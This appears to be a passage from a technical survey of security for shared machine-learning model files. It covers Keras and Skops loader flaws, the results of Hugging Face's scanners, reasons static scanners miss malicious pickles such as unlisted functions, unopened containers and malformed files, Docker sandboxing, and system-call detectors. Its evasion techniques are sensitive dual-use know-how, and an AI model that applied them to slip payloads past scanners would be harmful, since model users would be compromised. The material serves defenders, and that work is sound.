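An ordinary model produces a list of familiar layers, along with entries for things like number types and the starting values of weights. The entry `__lambda__` marks embedded bytecode. The publisher should explain any use of `Lambda`, `TFSMLayer`, `TorchModuleWrapper` or a module outside Keras. A `function` entry should name something a model plausibly needs, such as a loss function. A name beginning with `keras` doesn't show that the entry is safe, since CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 relied on Keras's own functions.

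The script reads only the description, so it would not reveal a reference to another file hidden in the weights.

### Whether `safe_mode` is a security boundary

A security boundary is a protection that developers promise to defend, so any way through it counts as a flaw. Google's security team, which handles reports for Google-affiliated projects, declined to treat `safe_mode` as one. It closed the report about HDF5 files as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and told Digregorio and colleagues that they shouldn't rely on the setting and that its name was perhaps a poor choice. The team had changed its mind after the earlier report about reusing Keras's own functions. In a separate exchange, it wrote that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible", because models are code.

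Google's team also said that it did not speak for the Keras developers, who might see things differently. The Keras team did acknowledge the problem when Digregorio and colleagues contacted it privately through GitHub, and it extended `safe_mode` to HDF5. The person who reported the flaw had suggested a simpler remedy, an error message stating that the old format did not support the setting.

The flaws of 2026 support Google's assessment. Keras has to rebuild complete models with many kinds of layer, and each kind gives its developers another chance to forget a check. PyTorch's restricted loader is easier to secure because it rebuilds little more than arrays. The Keras team was still right to fix the flaw, because without the fix an unskilled attacker could put a malicious Lambda layer in an `.h5` file and run code on the machine of a user who had explicitly asked for safe loading. Leaving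 `safe_mode` on has no drawback for most models and stops the simplest attacks, but someone loading a stranger's file should still plan for the possibility that it runs code.

### Skops and the list of types

Scikit-learn is a library for established machine-learning methods such as decision trees. Its users have traditionally saved models with pickle or with joblib, which is based on pickle. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as a safer alternative. A `.skops` file is a ZIP archive whose `schema.json` describes the model as a tree of nodes, each with its own method of rebuilding part of the model. Skops trusts certain common types and asks the user to approve any others:

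```python
import skops.io as sio

print(sio.get_untrusted_types(file="model.skops"))
model = sio.load("model.skops", trusted=["some_library.Scaler"])
```

The first call lists the types that need approval. The user looks each one up and passes the acceptable ones to `load`, which fails if the file contains any others. Passing the whole list straight to `load` approves every type without review. An older option, `trusted=True`, had the same effect, and parts of Skops used it internally without the user asking for it. That became CVE-2024-37065, the only Skops CVE before the work of Digregorio and colleagues.

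Two of the flaws they found would have fooled even a careful reviewer, because Skops checked one piece of information and then used another. CVE-2025-54413 concerned nodes that fetch a method or other attribute from an object. Each node contains the names of a module, a class and the attribute. Skops showed the user the module and class, but its loader used only the attribute name, which nobody had checked. The user might approve `builtins.int`, Python's type for whole numbers, while the loader fetched something unrelated. An attacker could link several of these nodes to get from a harmless scikit-learn object to the Python functions that run text as code.

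CVE-2025-54412 concerned nodes that call functions from `operator`, a module in Python's standard library. Skops checked the full name in the file, including the module, but when it loaded the model, it looked up only the last part of the name in `operator`. A file could therefore display a name that seemed to belong to scikit-learn and call a different function, including one that can call other functions.

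Skops 0.12.0 fixes both flaws. The module and class in an attribute node must now match the object that Skops uses, and the list it gives the user includes the attribute. For the other kind of node, Skops accepts only `operator` as the module.

CVE-2025-54886 was in the Skops feature that generates model cards, which are pages of documentation for a model. Skops loads the model to generate its card, and if the file was not a ZIP archive, Skops silently used joblib instead, which can run arbitrary code. The file's extension made no difference, so a pickle renamed `model.skops` would have run its payload while the user was writing documentation. Version 0.13.0 refuses to use joblib here unless the user passes `allow_pickle`, and it is the oldest version without any of these flaws.

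### What Hugging Face's scanners reported

A hub's scanners might catch a file that the loader would wrongly accept. To test this, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their six exploits, undisguised, to Hugging Face with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. They also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious one, or no Lambda layer. Hugging Face shows each scanner's result and a final label based on the most severe result.

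| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 (`.keras`) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 (`.keras`) | Suspicious | Never finished | None |
| CVE-2025-9905, a malicious Lambda layer (`.h5`) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| CVE-2025-54413 (`.skops`) | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| CVE-2025-54412 (`.skops`) | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
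| CVE-2025-54886 (a pickle named `.skops`) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer (`.keras`) | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer (both formats) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer (both formats) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Two other scanners, Picklescan and the general antivirus program ClamAV, flagged none of the files. Picklescan classed them all as "not a pickle". It misclassified the one that was a pickle because of its `.skops` extension, and flagged the same file when the researchers uploaded it with the extension `.pkl`.

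The two "Safe" labels are the most worrying result. Neither Protect AI nor JFrog supported Skops, but Protect AI reported "No issue" instead of stating that it could not check the format. Hugging Face, which had introduced Skops, then displayed the absence of a warning as "Safe".

Both scanners flagged harmless Lambda layers, which JFrog described as containing malicious code. Protect AI flagged the harmless layer in a `.keras` file but missed the malicious one. The test covered only 11 files, so it can't show how often the scanners make mistakes, and the companies may have improved their scanners since.

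### How much practitioners trust the word "safe"

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about how comfortable they would feel loading a shared model, without revealing that the survey was about security. Of the 62 people who completed it, 53 had loaded or shared models before, and the results cover only those 53. Participants rated short pieces of loading code from 1 to 10. The two Keras examples differed only in the value of `safe_mode`.

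| Code shown | Mean comfort | Worried about arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Some increase in comfort is reasonable, since loading with `safe_mode` on is safer than loading with it off, but too few participants were still worried. Only eight of the 53 thought that a model loaded in safe mode might run arbitrary code. They were four of the nine participants who gave cybersecurity as their main field and four of the other 44. Participants also felt more comfortable with Keras's setting than with PyTorch's, although PyTorch's allows a file to do much less. The settings' names may partly explain this, but the researchers had also told participants that the PyTorch option required separate code for the model's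 definition, which some may have seen as an extra risk.

The difference for Keras is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹). However, the researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contact, so the sample may not be representative, and they describe the findings as indicative only. Participants rated code on a page, so the survey doesn't show what they would do with a real file. Seeing both versions of the same code may also have drawn their attention to the setting and exaggerated its effect.

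In the same survey, 39 of the 53 participants said that using a hub that scans its models, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable loading a shared model.

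## Scanning a model file before it is loaded

Most scanners on model hubs are static, meaning they inspect a file without running it. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences between implementations of pickle, describes scanners as the most widely deployed protection for pickle models. Unlike a restricted loader, a scanner never stops a harmless model from working, because the user decides what to do with the result. But the result can be hard to use, since scanners miss some malicious files, and malicious files are so rare that most alarms are false.

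### How a static scanner works

A typical scanner takes four steps:

1. It identifies the file's format from the extension, the first few bytes or both.
2. It finds the part that can contain instructions, such as `data.pkl` in a PyTorch archive or the graph in a SavedModel.
3. It lists the callables that the pickle imports, or the operations in the graph.
4. It compares them with an allowlist, a denylist or both, and reports any problem.

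For the harmless pickle that prints "hello", the third step produces one name, `builtins.print`. A denylist of dangerous functions would probably leave out `print`, so a scanner using one would report nothing. A scanner using an allowlist of functions that models need would flag the file, because `print` would not be on the list. Neither scanner would normally check what the file prints. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of existing scanners.

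The table compares four scanners that anyone can run. Ali and Case measured the times.

| Scanner | How it decides | What it reads | Median time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Uses a denylist and an allowlist, and leaves the user to judge anything on neither | Pickle and some archives that contain it | 0.07 seconds |
| ModelScan | Uses a denylist | Pickle, Keras HDF5, SavedModel | 2.33 seconds |
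| Fickling's safety check | Uses a short allowlist of Python built-ins such as `set` and `bool` | Mainly plain pickle | 0.06 seconds |
| ModelAudit | Uses a denylist and patterns that suggest known vulnerabilities | Pickle, PyTorch archives, SavedModel and others | 2.45 seconds |

Hugging Face runs five scanners, according to Pradhan and colleagues. PickleScan and commercial products from JFrog and Protect AI look for dangerous model files, while ClamAV and VirusTotal look for ordinary malware. The hub labels each file with the most severe result. Protect AI makes ModelScan but runs a separate, closed product on the hub, so ModelScan's scores are only a rough guide to what users see there.

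In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected Hugging Face's results for 9,544 pickle files from repositories that were less than about a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month.

| Hugging Face's result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No result | 685 | 7% |

Qin and colleagues examined all 21 "unsafe" files and all 685 without a result, and found nothing malicious. All 21 "unsafe" labels were therefore false positives, mostly on YOLO models. Harmless files are overrepresented in the sample because Hugging Face removes many malicious ones before they become popular. But almost a third of the files had a caution, which is more than most users could investigate.

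Of the 10,023 repositories in the survey, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found a much higher share in March 2025, but their figure included older repositories.

### Scores on the same 336 files

Ali and Case ran the four scanners on the 252 harmless and 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues had collected to test PickleBall.

| Scanner | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
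|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| PickleScan | 5 of 84 (6.0%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelAudit | 2 of 84 (2.4%) | 91 of 252 (36.1%) |
| Fickling | 82 of 84 (97.6%) | 252 of 252 (100%) |

Each scanner did slightly better than the table suggests, because one of the 84 "malicious" files contains no payload. Ali and Case found the error, as did Qin and colleagues, who ran the file in a sandbox to check. Kellas and colleagues had earlier obtained the same counts for ModelScan, although they write in one sentence that it had no false positives.

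ModelScan and PickleScan flagged the same 16 harmless files because of `getattr`, a function that is useful to attackers but that some ordinary models also need. When both scanners flag a file for this reason, the second alert is almost no further evidence that the file is malicious.

Many of ModelAudit's false positives came from its search for known vulnerabilities. It flagged ordinary dictionaries of weights as attempts to exploit CVE-2026-24747, the memory flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader. It also flagged the names of some TorchScript parameters as dangerous functions.

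Fickling's result looks disastrous, but other researchers got very different ones:

| Test of fickling | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case, PickleBall's files | 2 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| Ohayon and colleagues, nearly the same files | 88% | 43% |
| Pradhan and colleagues, their own files | 3,000 of 3,000 | 2,834 of 3,000 |
| Qin and colleagues, files from Hugging Face | Does not apply | 99.6% of those it could read |

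Ali and Case explain that fickling could not parse PyTorch's archive formats and crashed on some opcodes, which accounts for the missed files. Qin and colleagues blame the false positives on fickling's default allowlist, which is so short that almost any real model contains something not on it.

A scanner's score also depends on how researchers run the tool and count its failures. Pradhan and colleagues called fickling from Python rather than from the command line. Ohayon and colleagues probably left out the files that fickling could not read, because their percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of files in their collection. They also report that ModelScan flagged every harmless file, while two other teams using almost the same collection counted 16 harmless files flagged. Scores are therefore hard to interpret without the scanner's version, its settings and the rule for counting errors.

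An "unsafe" verdict from fickling's default check is nearly useless by itself, since almost every model gets one. Fickling's translation of the pickle into Python is much more useful.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a scanner with a low error rate produces mostly false alarms if nearly all the files are harmless. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, or about 39 per 100,000. Suppose that ModelScan checks 100,000 models and makes errors at the same rates as on PickleBall's files:

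- It catches 75 of every 84 malicious models, so it raises about 35 true alarms (39 × 75/84).
- It flags 16 of every 252 harmless models, so it raises about 6,350 false alarms (99,961 × 16/252).
- About one alarm in 180 is real.

PickleScan would do about as well, with one in 170 of its alarms being real. ModelAudit would catch three more malicious models than ModelScan but raise about 36,100 false alarms, so only one in 950 of its alarms would be real.

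In this example, an alarm still raises the chance that a model is malicious from about one in 2,600 to one in 180, while a clean result from ModelScan lowers it to about one in 22,000. Someone choosing a single model can usually avoid a flagged file easily, but a company that had to check all 6,400 alarms at ten minutes each would need more than 1,000 hours.

One assumption behind the calculation is that the true rate is 39 per 100,000, although Ali and Case counted only models that did something harmful while being observed. With MalHug's lower figure of 13 per 100,000, about one alarm in 550 would be real.

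It also wrongly assumes that PickleBall's harmless models are typical of a hub. Kellas and colleagues favoured libraries with their own model classes. Most models on Hugging Face are simpler or don't use pickle, so they should cause fewer false alarms.

Finally, it assumes that the malicious sample is typical. Earlier detection tools had found nearly all of these files, and undetected malicious files may be harder to catch.

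Ali and Case ran all the static scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models, and at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. Manual inspection confirmed that eight of these, or about one in 71, were malicious, and the other 557 were false alarms. The share of real alarms was somewhat higher than in the example, partly because the sample contained malicious models at about twice the rate. The scanners together also flagged less than 6% of the models, so ModelAudit's 36% false-positive rate clearly doesn't apply to the hub as a whole.

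### Why scanners miss malicious files

A scanner can fail at each of its four steps. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens with four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, and the versions of PickleScan and Protect AI's scanner that Hugging Face runs.

| Weakness | What Liu and colleagues tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete lists | 133 library functions useful to an attacker | The best scanner missed 89%, and the others missed nearly all |
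| Containers that scanners can't open | 22 routes by which five libraries load a pickle | All four scanners missed 19 |
| Damaged files that still load | 9 kinds of file that cause an error in a scanner | 7 got past all four scanners |

**Incomplete lists.** Python's standard library and packages such as NumPy contain many functions that can run a program or execute text as code while doing something else. Liu and colleagues searched for them first automatically, with help from a language model, and then by hand. The 89% is a share of these functions, not of attacks, and most attackers still use functions that every scanner flags. But a denylist can never be complete, because libraries keep adding functions. Five of ModelScan's nine misses on PickleBall's files were due to functions not on its list.

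PickleScan partly avoids this problem by showing users the imports it doesn't recognise. Liu and colleagues think this works poorly in practice, because harmless models trigger the same notice so often that users stop reading it, and because some dangerous functions have names that sound innocent.

**Containers that scanners can't open.** Libraries accept pickles inside several kinds of archive and compressed file, sometimes one inside another, including some old formats that the libraries no longer write. If a scanner can't open one of these containers, it misses the pickle inside. Attackers have begun to exploit this. According to Ali and Case, the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 was in an old PyTorch archive format that Liu and colleagues had tested.

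A scanner may stop with an error on a malformed file that the library continues to load, or the library may run the payload before it reaches the damage. The two models that ReversingLabs found in early 2025 are real-world examples. A scanner could avoid much of this problem by reporting its own errors as warnings instead of reporting nothing.

A scanner can recognise every function in a file and still miss a harmful use of them. Pradhan and colleagues made 3,000 malicious files by adding payloads to copies of 1,000 harmless models in three ways. PickleScan and ModelScan detected none of them. Two of the three attacks used functions that were not on the scanners' denylists. The third replaced a standard Python class with a malicious version, then used the class's original name, which allowlists accept. When the researchers uploaded examples to Hugging Face, PickleScan marked the first two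 kinds as suspicious, but all five scanners passed the third.

All three attacks also require the victim to install a package or download an extra Python module. A scanner that reads only the model can't check that code, so a clean result doesn't show that the code is safe.

Scanners can also fail to distinguish malicious TensorFlow models from harmless ones that use the same operations. When Ali and Case scanned the four TensorAbuse attacks, ModelScan flagged two and ModelAudit flagged all four. However, both scanners gave the same warnings for harmless models with the same operations, so Ali and Case did not count the warnings as detections.

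Ohayon and colleagues describe a file from Hugging Face that ran an operating-system command when loaded, although its imports looked like those of an ordinary scikit-learn model. ClamAV marked it as suspicious, and every other scanner marked it as safe.

### What the vendors fixed

After Liu and colleagues reported their findings, Protect AI paid them $6,000 and updated its online scanner to deal with some of the containers and functions. More than 40 of their reports were still awaiting review when they published their paper.

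Library developers can sometimes close a gap more thoroughly by stopping their library from loading pickle from an unusual container. Keras did this for one loading route in version 3.9.0. Nvidia closed one route in NeMo, its library for building speech and language models, but postponed work on another for a year because the fix would have made NeMo unusable. TorchServe's developers considered the route in their software, which runs PyTorch models, an intended feature.

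Later tests suggest that scanners handle published attacks better than before, but unevenly. Ali and Case tested newer versions on 15 dangerous functions and 10 kinds of packaging, most of them from Liu and colleagues' work:

| Scanner | Dangerous functions caught (of 15) | Packaging handled (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 7 | 2 |
| PickleScan | 11 | 3 |
| Fickling | 15 | 3 |
| ModelAudit | 14 | 5 |

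The 15 functions include obvious ones such as `exec`, so this was an easier test than the original. On 57 of the less obvious examples, Pradhan and colleagues found that PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none. Fickling caught all 57, but it would have flagged almost any file.

Older attacks become less effective. PickleScan used to miss payloads in any pickle after the first in a file, but its developers fixed this after a researcher published the technique. Pradhan and colleagues propose a broader fix, in which the tool checks whether someone has tampered with the installed Python modules. Their modified version of fickling did slightly better on their own files.

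### Scanners that learn, and scanners that use language models

Ohayon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise malicious pickles instead of relying on a list. Its only inputs are each opcode's share of all the opcodes in the file. They used 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious.

They report an F1 score of 90.01% on this collection, against 62.75% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files that a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The comparison seems to mix two formulas. The published rates fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which the classifier caught 14 malicious files and wrongly flagged four harmless ones. The formula that matches the scanners' scores gives the classifier 82%. The 90.01% figure is the average of that score and the equivalent score for harmless files. The classifier still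 scores higher than the scanners, but by less than the paper suggests.

The classifier did worse on unfamiliar files. When Ohayon and colleagues tested it on PickleBall's collection without retraining, it caught 93% of the malicious files but flagged 39% of the harmless ones, while PickleScan caught 97% and flagged about 7%. The paper's abstract compares the classifier with PickleBall's restricted loader, which scored lower, but omits PickleScan's higher score.

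The classifier handled unusual packaging better. It detected all nine test files that the researchers recreated from Liu and colleagues' work, and five real malicious files, of which PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four. Its main limitation is that opcodes don't include names or arguments. A pickle that calls `print` can have exactly the same opcodes as one that calls `posix.system`, in which case the classifier would give both the same score.

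DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, examines names and arguments in context. It lets the machine-learning library open the file, so it finds the same pickles the library would load. It takes over before the pickle runs and follows the opcodes without making any risky calls. It then filters out the routine steps and uses a language model to check whether the rest make sense for rebuilding a model. For one malicious file, the filtering reduced a record of 258 steps to two, an import of `eval` and the call that used it.

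DITTO detected all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones over three runs. At those rates, a scan of 100,000 models with 39 malicious ones would produce about 700 false alarms, and one alarm in 19 would be real. Checking every alarm would then be far more practical.

These results need an independent test. Qin and colleagues built the collection themselves, partly from files they had used to study the weaknesses of other scanners. It had only 92 malicious files, so a scanner that misses around 3% of such files could still have caught them all. An attacker might also put text in a pickle to mislead the language model. DITTO uses the library's own code to open an untrusted file, so running it in a sandbox is safer.

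Evidence for language-model review of TensorFlow graphs is much weaker. Nabeel and Starov propose it as a second check for models that have passed an ordinary scanner, but they give no error rates. They advise treating a model as compromised if the ordinary scanner raises any warning. Because so many alarms are false, this rule would reject many harmless models, but it is reasonable for someone who can easily choose another model.

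### How to read each result

Scanners vary in the words they use for similar results, and two scanners sometimes mean different things by the same word. The most important question is whether the scanner read the part of the file that could run code.

| Result | What it usually means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | The scanner found something on its denylist | Do not load the file. Look for a safetensors version from the publisher, or find the import and its arguments in a disassembly |
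| "Suspicious" or "Caution" | The file uses something unfamiliar, or something with both harmless and harmful uses | Look up the name in the library's source code, and try the restricted loader |
| "No issue" | The scanner found nothing it recognised as dangerous, or did not support the format | Check that the scanner supports the format. If it does, treat the result as weak evidence of safety |
| "Safe" as an overall label | No scanner raised an alarm, but some may not have read the file | Look at the separate results behind the label |
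| "Not a model" or "not a pickle" | The scanner did not recognise the format and probably did not inspect the contents | Treat the file as unscanned |
| An error, or no result | The scan failed or has not finished | Wait or scan again. If the scanner keeps failing, do not load the file to see whether it works |

"No issue" is the easiest of these to misread, as shown when Hugging Face labelled malicious Skops files "Safe". "Not a model" is clearer, because users can at least tell from it that the scanner did not check the file.

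A scan result applies only to the version of the file that the scanner read, so anyone who relies on it should pin that version's commit hash.

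## Running an untrusted model in isolation and watching it

A model can pass every scanner and still contain hostile code, so anyone who has to use a stranger's model should first run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. This reduces the damage a payload can do and lets researchers watch how the model behaves, which can reveal attacks that scanners miss.

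### Setting up the sandbox

The sandbox should have no network connection, no credentials and only one folder that the model can change. The model should run under an account without administrator rights, with limits on memory, processing power and time. The following command sets this up on Linux with Docker, a widely used program for running containers:

```bash
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=1g \
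  --user 10001:10001 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 8g --cpus 4 --pids-limit 256 \
  -v "$PWD/model:/model:ro" -v "$PWD/test.py:/test.py:ro" \
  model-sandbox timeout -s KILL 600 python /test.py
```

Here `model-sandbox` is a container image that the user builds beforehand, with Python and the machine-learning library installed from their official sources. The user also writes `test.py`, which loads the model and makes a prediction. The model must already be on the disk, because the container can't download anything.

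| Restriction | Part of the command | What a payload can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| No network | `--network none` | Send out data, fetch a second program or open a reverse shell |
| No credentials | The two `-v` options share only the model and the script | Read the user's keys, tokens and documents |
| Read-only files | `--read-only`, `:ro` and `--tmpfs /tmp` | Change anything except temporary files, which disappear when the container stops |
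| Unprivileged user | `--user`, `--cap-drop` and `no-new-privileges` | Use administrator powers, which can help it escape |
| Limits | `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` and `timeout` | Exhaust the machine or mine cryptocurrency for hours |

Most harmless models should work under these restrictions. Digregorio and colleagues recorded how ordinary models use the operating system. To load a PyTorch model, the library needed to read its own files and the model's folder, write to certain temporary folders, print messages and check the time. Loading a Keras model, or making a prediction with Keras or TensorFlow, also involved reading some system information. None of this required a network connection.

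A few shortcuts would undo the container's protection. If the user shares their whole home folder with the container, the payload can read the keys stored there. It can also read any access token passed to the container as an environment variable. Docker's `--privileged` option removes most of the isolation. A program that can reach Docker's control socket can start a new container with full access to the machine.

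### What a container does and does not isolate

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. However, the program still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and enforces permissions. A payload that exploits a flaw in the kernel can escape the container and take over the host. One version of the fake Qwen2 malware tried to escape its container.

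A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a payload that takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. This makes a virtual machine the better choice for a file that a scanner has flagged or that needs an unrestricted load. Ali and Case analysed malicious models in virtual machines that held no sensitive data. On Windows and macOS, Docker Desktop runs containers inside a virtual machine, but it can share the user's folders with them, so the user has to choose those folders carefully.

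Access to a graphics processor weakens a container's isolation. Docker's `--gpus` option lets the program send requests directly to the graphics driver, which is large and complicated and runs partly in the host's kernel. A flaw in the driver could let a payload crash the machine or escape the container. The `--memory` option does not limit memory on the graphics card, so a payload could disrupt other programs that use the card.

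A first test rarely needs a graphics processor, because most models can load and make one prediction on an ordinary processor, if slowly. For a model too large for this, a separate machine with nothing valuable on it is safer than a container on a shared server. Any program on a rented cloud server may be able to retrieve the server's account credentials over the local network, so the user should remove the server's account permissions first.

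### If a malicious file has already run

A payload may have acted even if loading ended in an error. Someone who has loaded a malicious file outside a sandbox should assume that the attacker has everything their account could reach, and respond in this order:

1. **Disconnect the machine** from wired and wireless networks. This stops a reverse shell or an upload that is still in progress. On a work machine, the next step is to tell the security team, who may want it left on because switching it off erases evidence in memory.
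2. **Replace keys and passwords from a different device.** Creating a new key is not enough, because the old one works until its owner revokes it. The list includes SSH keys, tokens for cloud services and model hubs, and passwords saved in the browser. Signing out of all active sessions matters too, since a stolen session can work without a password. Cryptocurrency has to move to a new wallet. The logs of each service may show whether the attacker has already used a key, for example to change models that the victim publishes.
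3. **Rebuild the machine** by erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system. Documents can come back from a backup, but programs and start-up files such as `~/.bashrc` should come from a clean source.

The machine still needs to be rebuilt after the model is deleted. Ali and Case describe 21 ways a payload can keep its access, including scheduled tasks, new user accounts, an extra SSH key, replaced system programs and fake copies of `torch.py` or `numpy.py`. Checking for all of them takes longer than reinstalling the system, and missing one lets the attacker back in.

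If the file ran only in a sandbox with the restrictions above, deleting the sandbox is normally enough.

### Watching system calls

A program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file, contact another computer or start another program. A detector that records system calls can therefore pick up these actions however the attacker has packaged the payload, which is a great advantage over scanners that have to recognise each function and archive format.

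Malicious calls are hard to spot because legitimate software makes the same ones. A single `torch.load` can produce thousands of system calls from PyTorch, the graphics software and other packages, and Ali and Case point out that the kernel cannot distinguish these from calls the model caused. For example, loading one harmless model opened a network socket, which Digregorio and colleagues traced to a helper package that the library had imported.

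A user can do a simple version of this with `strace`, a Linux tool that prints a program's system calls. If the container image includes it, putting `strace -f -e trace=execve,connect` before `python` in the Docker command lists every program that starts and every attempted connection. Python itself will appear, and Keras may run `uname`, which reports the type of operating system. Comparing the list with one from a trusted model that uses the same library helps identify unusual entries. An unexplained shell or an attempt to reach an outside address is a good reason to discard the model.

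### Three earlier detectors

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, built an early detector of this kind, which later papers call ModelTracer. It loads a model in a Docker container and records Python function calls and system calls. The warning signs it looks for are opening a socket, connecting to another computer, starting a program, changing a file's permissions, and running text as Python code.

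ModelTracer flagged 86 of 12,973 model files from Hugging Face, and the researchers confirmed 14 as malicious. Nine of these opened a reverse shell, three opened a web browser, and two ran trivial commands. The other 72 were false alarms, all caused by a socket that connected only to the machine itself and closed at once. Casey and colleagues also checked 383 randomly chosen models by hand and found no malicious ones, though a sample of this size could easily contain none even if ModelTracer had missed dozens.

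DynaHug, from April 2026, learns how models normally behave instead of using fixed warning signs. To build it, Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (*Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, 2026) loaded the 2,000 most-liked Hugging Face models for a given task, such as text generation, and counted how often each model made each type of system call. They used the counts to train a one-class classifier, which learns only from harmless examples and flags anything too different from them. Each task needs its own classifier.

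In the researchers' own tests, the text-generation classifier caught all 25 real malicious models and 1,986 of the 2,000 that the team made by adding payloads to harmless models. It wrongly flagged one of 2,025 harmless models. The classifier for feature-extraction models, which turn text into numbers for other programs, caught 13 of 17 real malicious models.

DynaHug did much worse in an independent test. Ali and Case ran it on the PickleBall collection, and it flagged every model, harmless or malicious. They attribute this to using the text-generation classifier on models for other tasks, which is a harder test than DynaHug's designers intended. The method may also be fragile, because the counts that most influenced its "malicious" verdicts were for calls that manage threads and processes, and Nambiar and colleagues acknowledge that recordings vary with the machine. The counts also don't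 show which file a program opened, so reading a private key looks the same as reading a vocabulary file.

RE-MOAT, which Digregorio and colleagues described in June 2026, uses allowlists of the actions a benign model needs, with separate lists for loading and prediction in each library. The researchers ran 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then checked by hand that an attacker could not abuse any action on the lists. Each list has 4 to 21 entries. Adding a new library takes an experienced analyst one or two days.

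To reduce noise, RE-MOAT imports libraries and starts up devices before it begins recording. It stops recording as soon as the loading or prediction function returns. It treats any action outside the list during that time as suspicious, without trying to determine whether the model or the library caused it.

RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks, including the four TensorAbuse models, without rules written for them. It flagged 23 of 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. The researchers only loaded the Hugging Face files and did not make predictions with them. They left out about 12% of the files they had collected because those models needed extra packages.

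### How ModelShield works

ModelShield, the detector that Ali and Case built, tries to link each system call to the part of the model's life that caused it. It works in five steps:

1. **Prepare the model.** ModelShield identifies the file's format from its description, extension and first few bytes, and picks one of five ready-made Python environments. It also generates an input for the model, such as a random image.
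2. **Wrap the functions.** It replaces loading functions such as `torch.load` with versions that do the same job but first attach a label to the current thread (a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others). The label identifies the model operation and whether the model is loading or executing. Once the model has loaded, ModelShield also wraps the functions it can call, such as `predict`.
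3. **Record system calls.** Small monitoring programs inside the kernel record each call with details such as the file's path or the network address. They use eBPF, a Linux feature for running such programs safely, and attach the current thread's label to each record.
4. **Follow the work.** When a thread starts another thread or program, the new one inherits the label. Python often reuses old threads for new tasks, so ModelShield updates the label before each task. It also keeps a family tree of threads and processes to identify calls that arrive without a label.
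5. **Match patterns.** ModelShield compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, each an ordered series of actions. Ali and Case, in *The Model Is the Malware*, a summary for the DEF CON 34 security conference, had listed 193.

The pattern for stealing credentials shows how the steps fit together. Suppose that a malicious model reads an SSH private key while loading and sends it to the attacker:

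| System call | What the model does | What ModelShield checks |
|---|---|---|
| `openat` | Opens `~/.ssh/id_rsa` | The path is a known credential file, opened for reading |
| `read` | Reads 1,800 bytes | The bytes come from that same file |
| `connect` | Contacts the attacker's server | The address is outside the machine |
| `sendto` | Sends 2,400 bytes | The data goes through that same connection, and the amount fits what the model read |

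The last two amounts differ because programs often convert data to text before sending it. A common method, Base64, makes the data a third larger, and ModelShield allows for this. If an attacker compressed the key or sent it in small pieces, the amounts sent might fall outside the expected range.

These checks prevent many false alarms. A harmless program may read the system file `/etc/hosts` to look up an address and then connect to a server to download weights. A detector based only on the order of the calls could mistake this for theft.

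A sandbox without a network can hide part of such an attack, because the connection fails before the payload sends anything. The attempt to connect should therefore count as enough evidence of an attack. Putting a worthless decoy key in the sandbox also helps, since a payload that finds nothing to steal may stop early.

### What ModelShield found

ModelShield raised no false alarms on PickleBall's 252 harmless models but detected only 47 of the 84 malicious ones (56%). The table compares it with the other detectors on almost the same files, using PickleBall's original labels. Digregorio and colleagues excluded three malicious files made for Windows and counted the one without a payload as harmless.

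| Detector | Tested by | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | Digregorio and colleagues | 38 of 80 | 1 of 254 |
| DynaHug | Ali and Case | 0 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| RE-MOAT | Digregorio and colleagues | 21 of 80 | 0 of 254 |
| ModelShield | Ali and Case | 37 of 84 | 0 of 252 |

ModelShield detected all 29 published evasion examples, which no static scanner had done. Changing the function or the packaging doesn't change the system calls the payload makes. However, Ali and Case used the same kind of payload, which reads an SSH private key, in every example except the four TensorAbuse attacks. The test therefore shows that repackaging a known attack does not hide it from ModelShield, but provides little evidence about how well ModelShield detects unfamiliar attacks.

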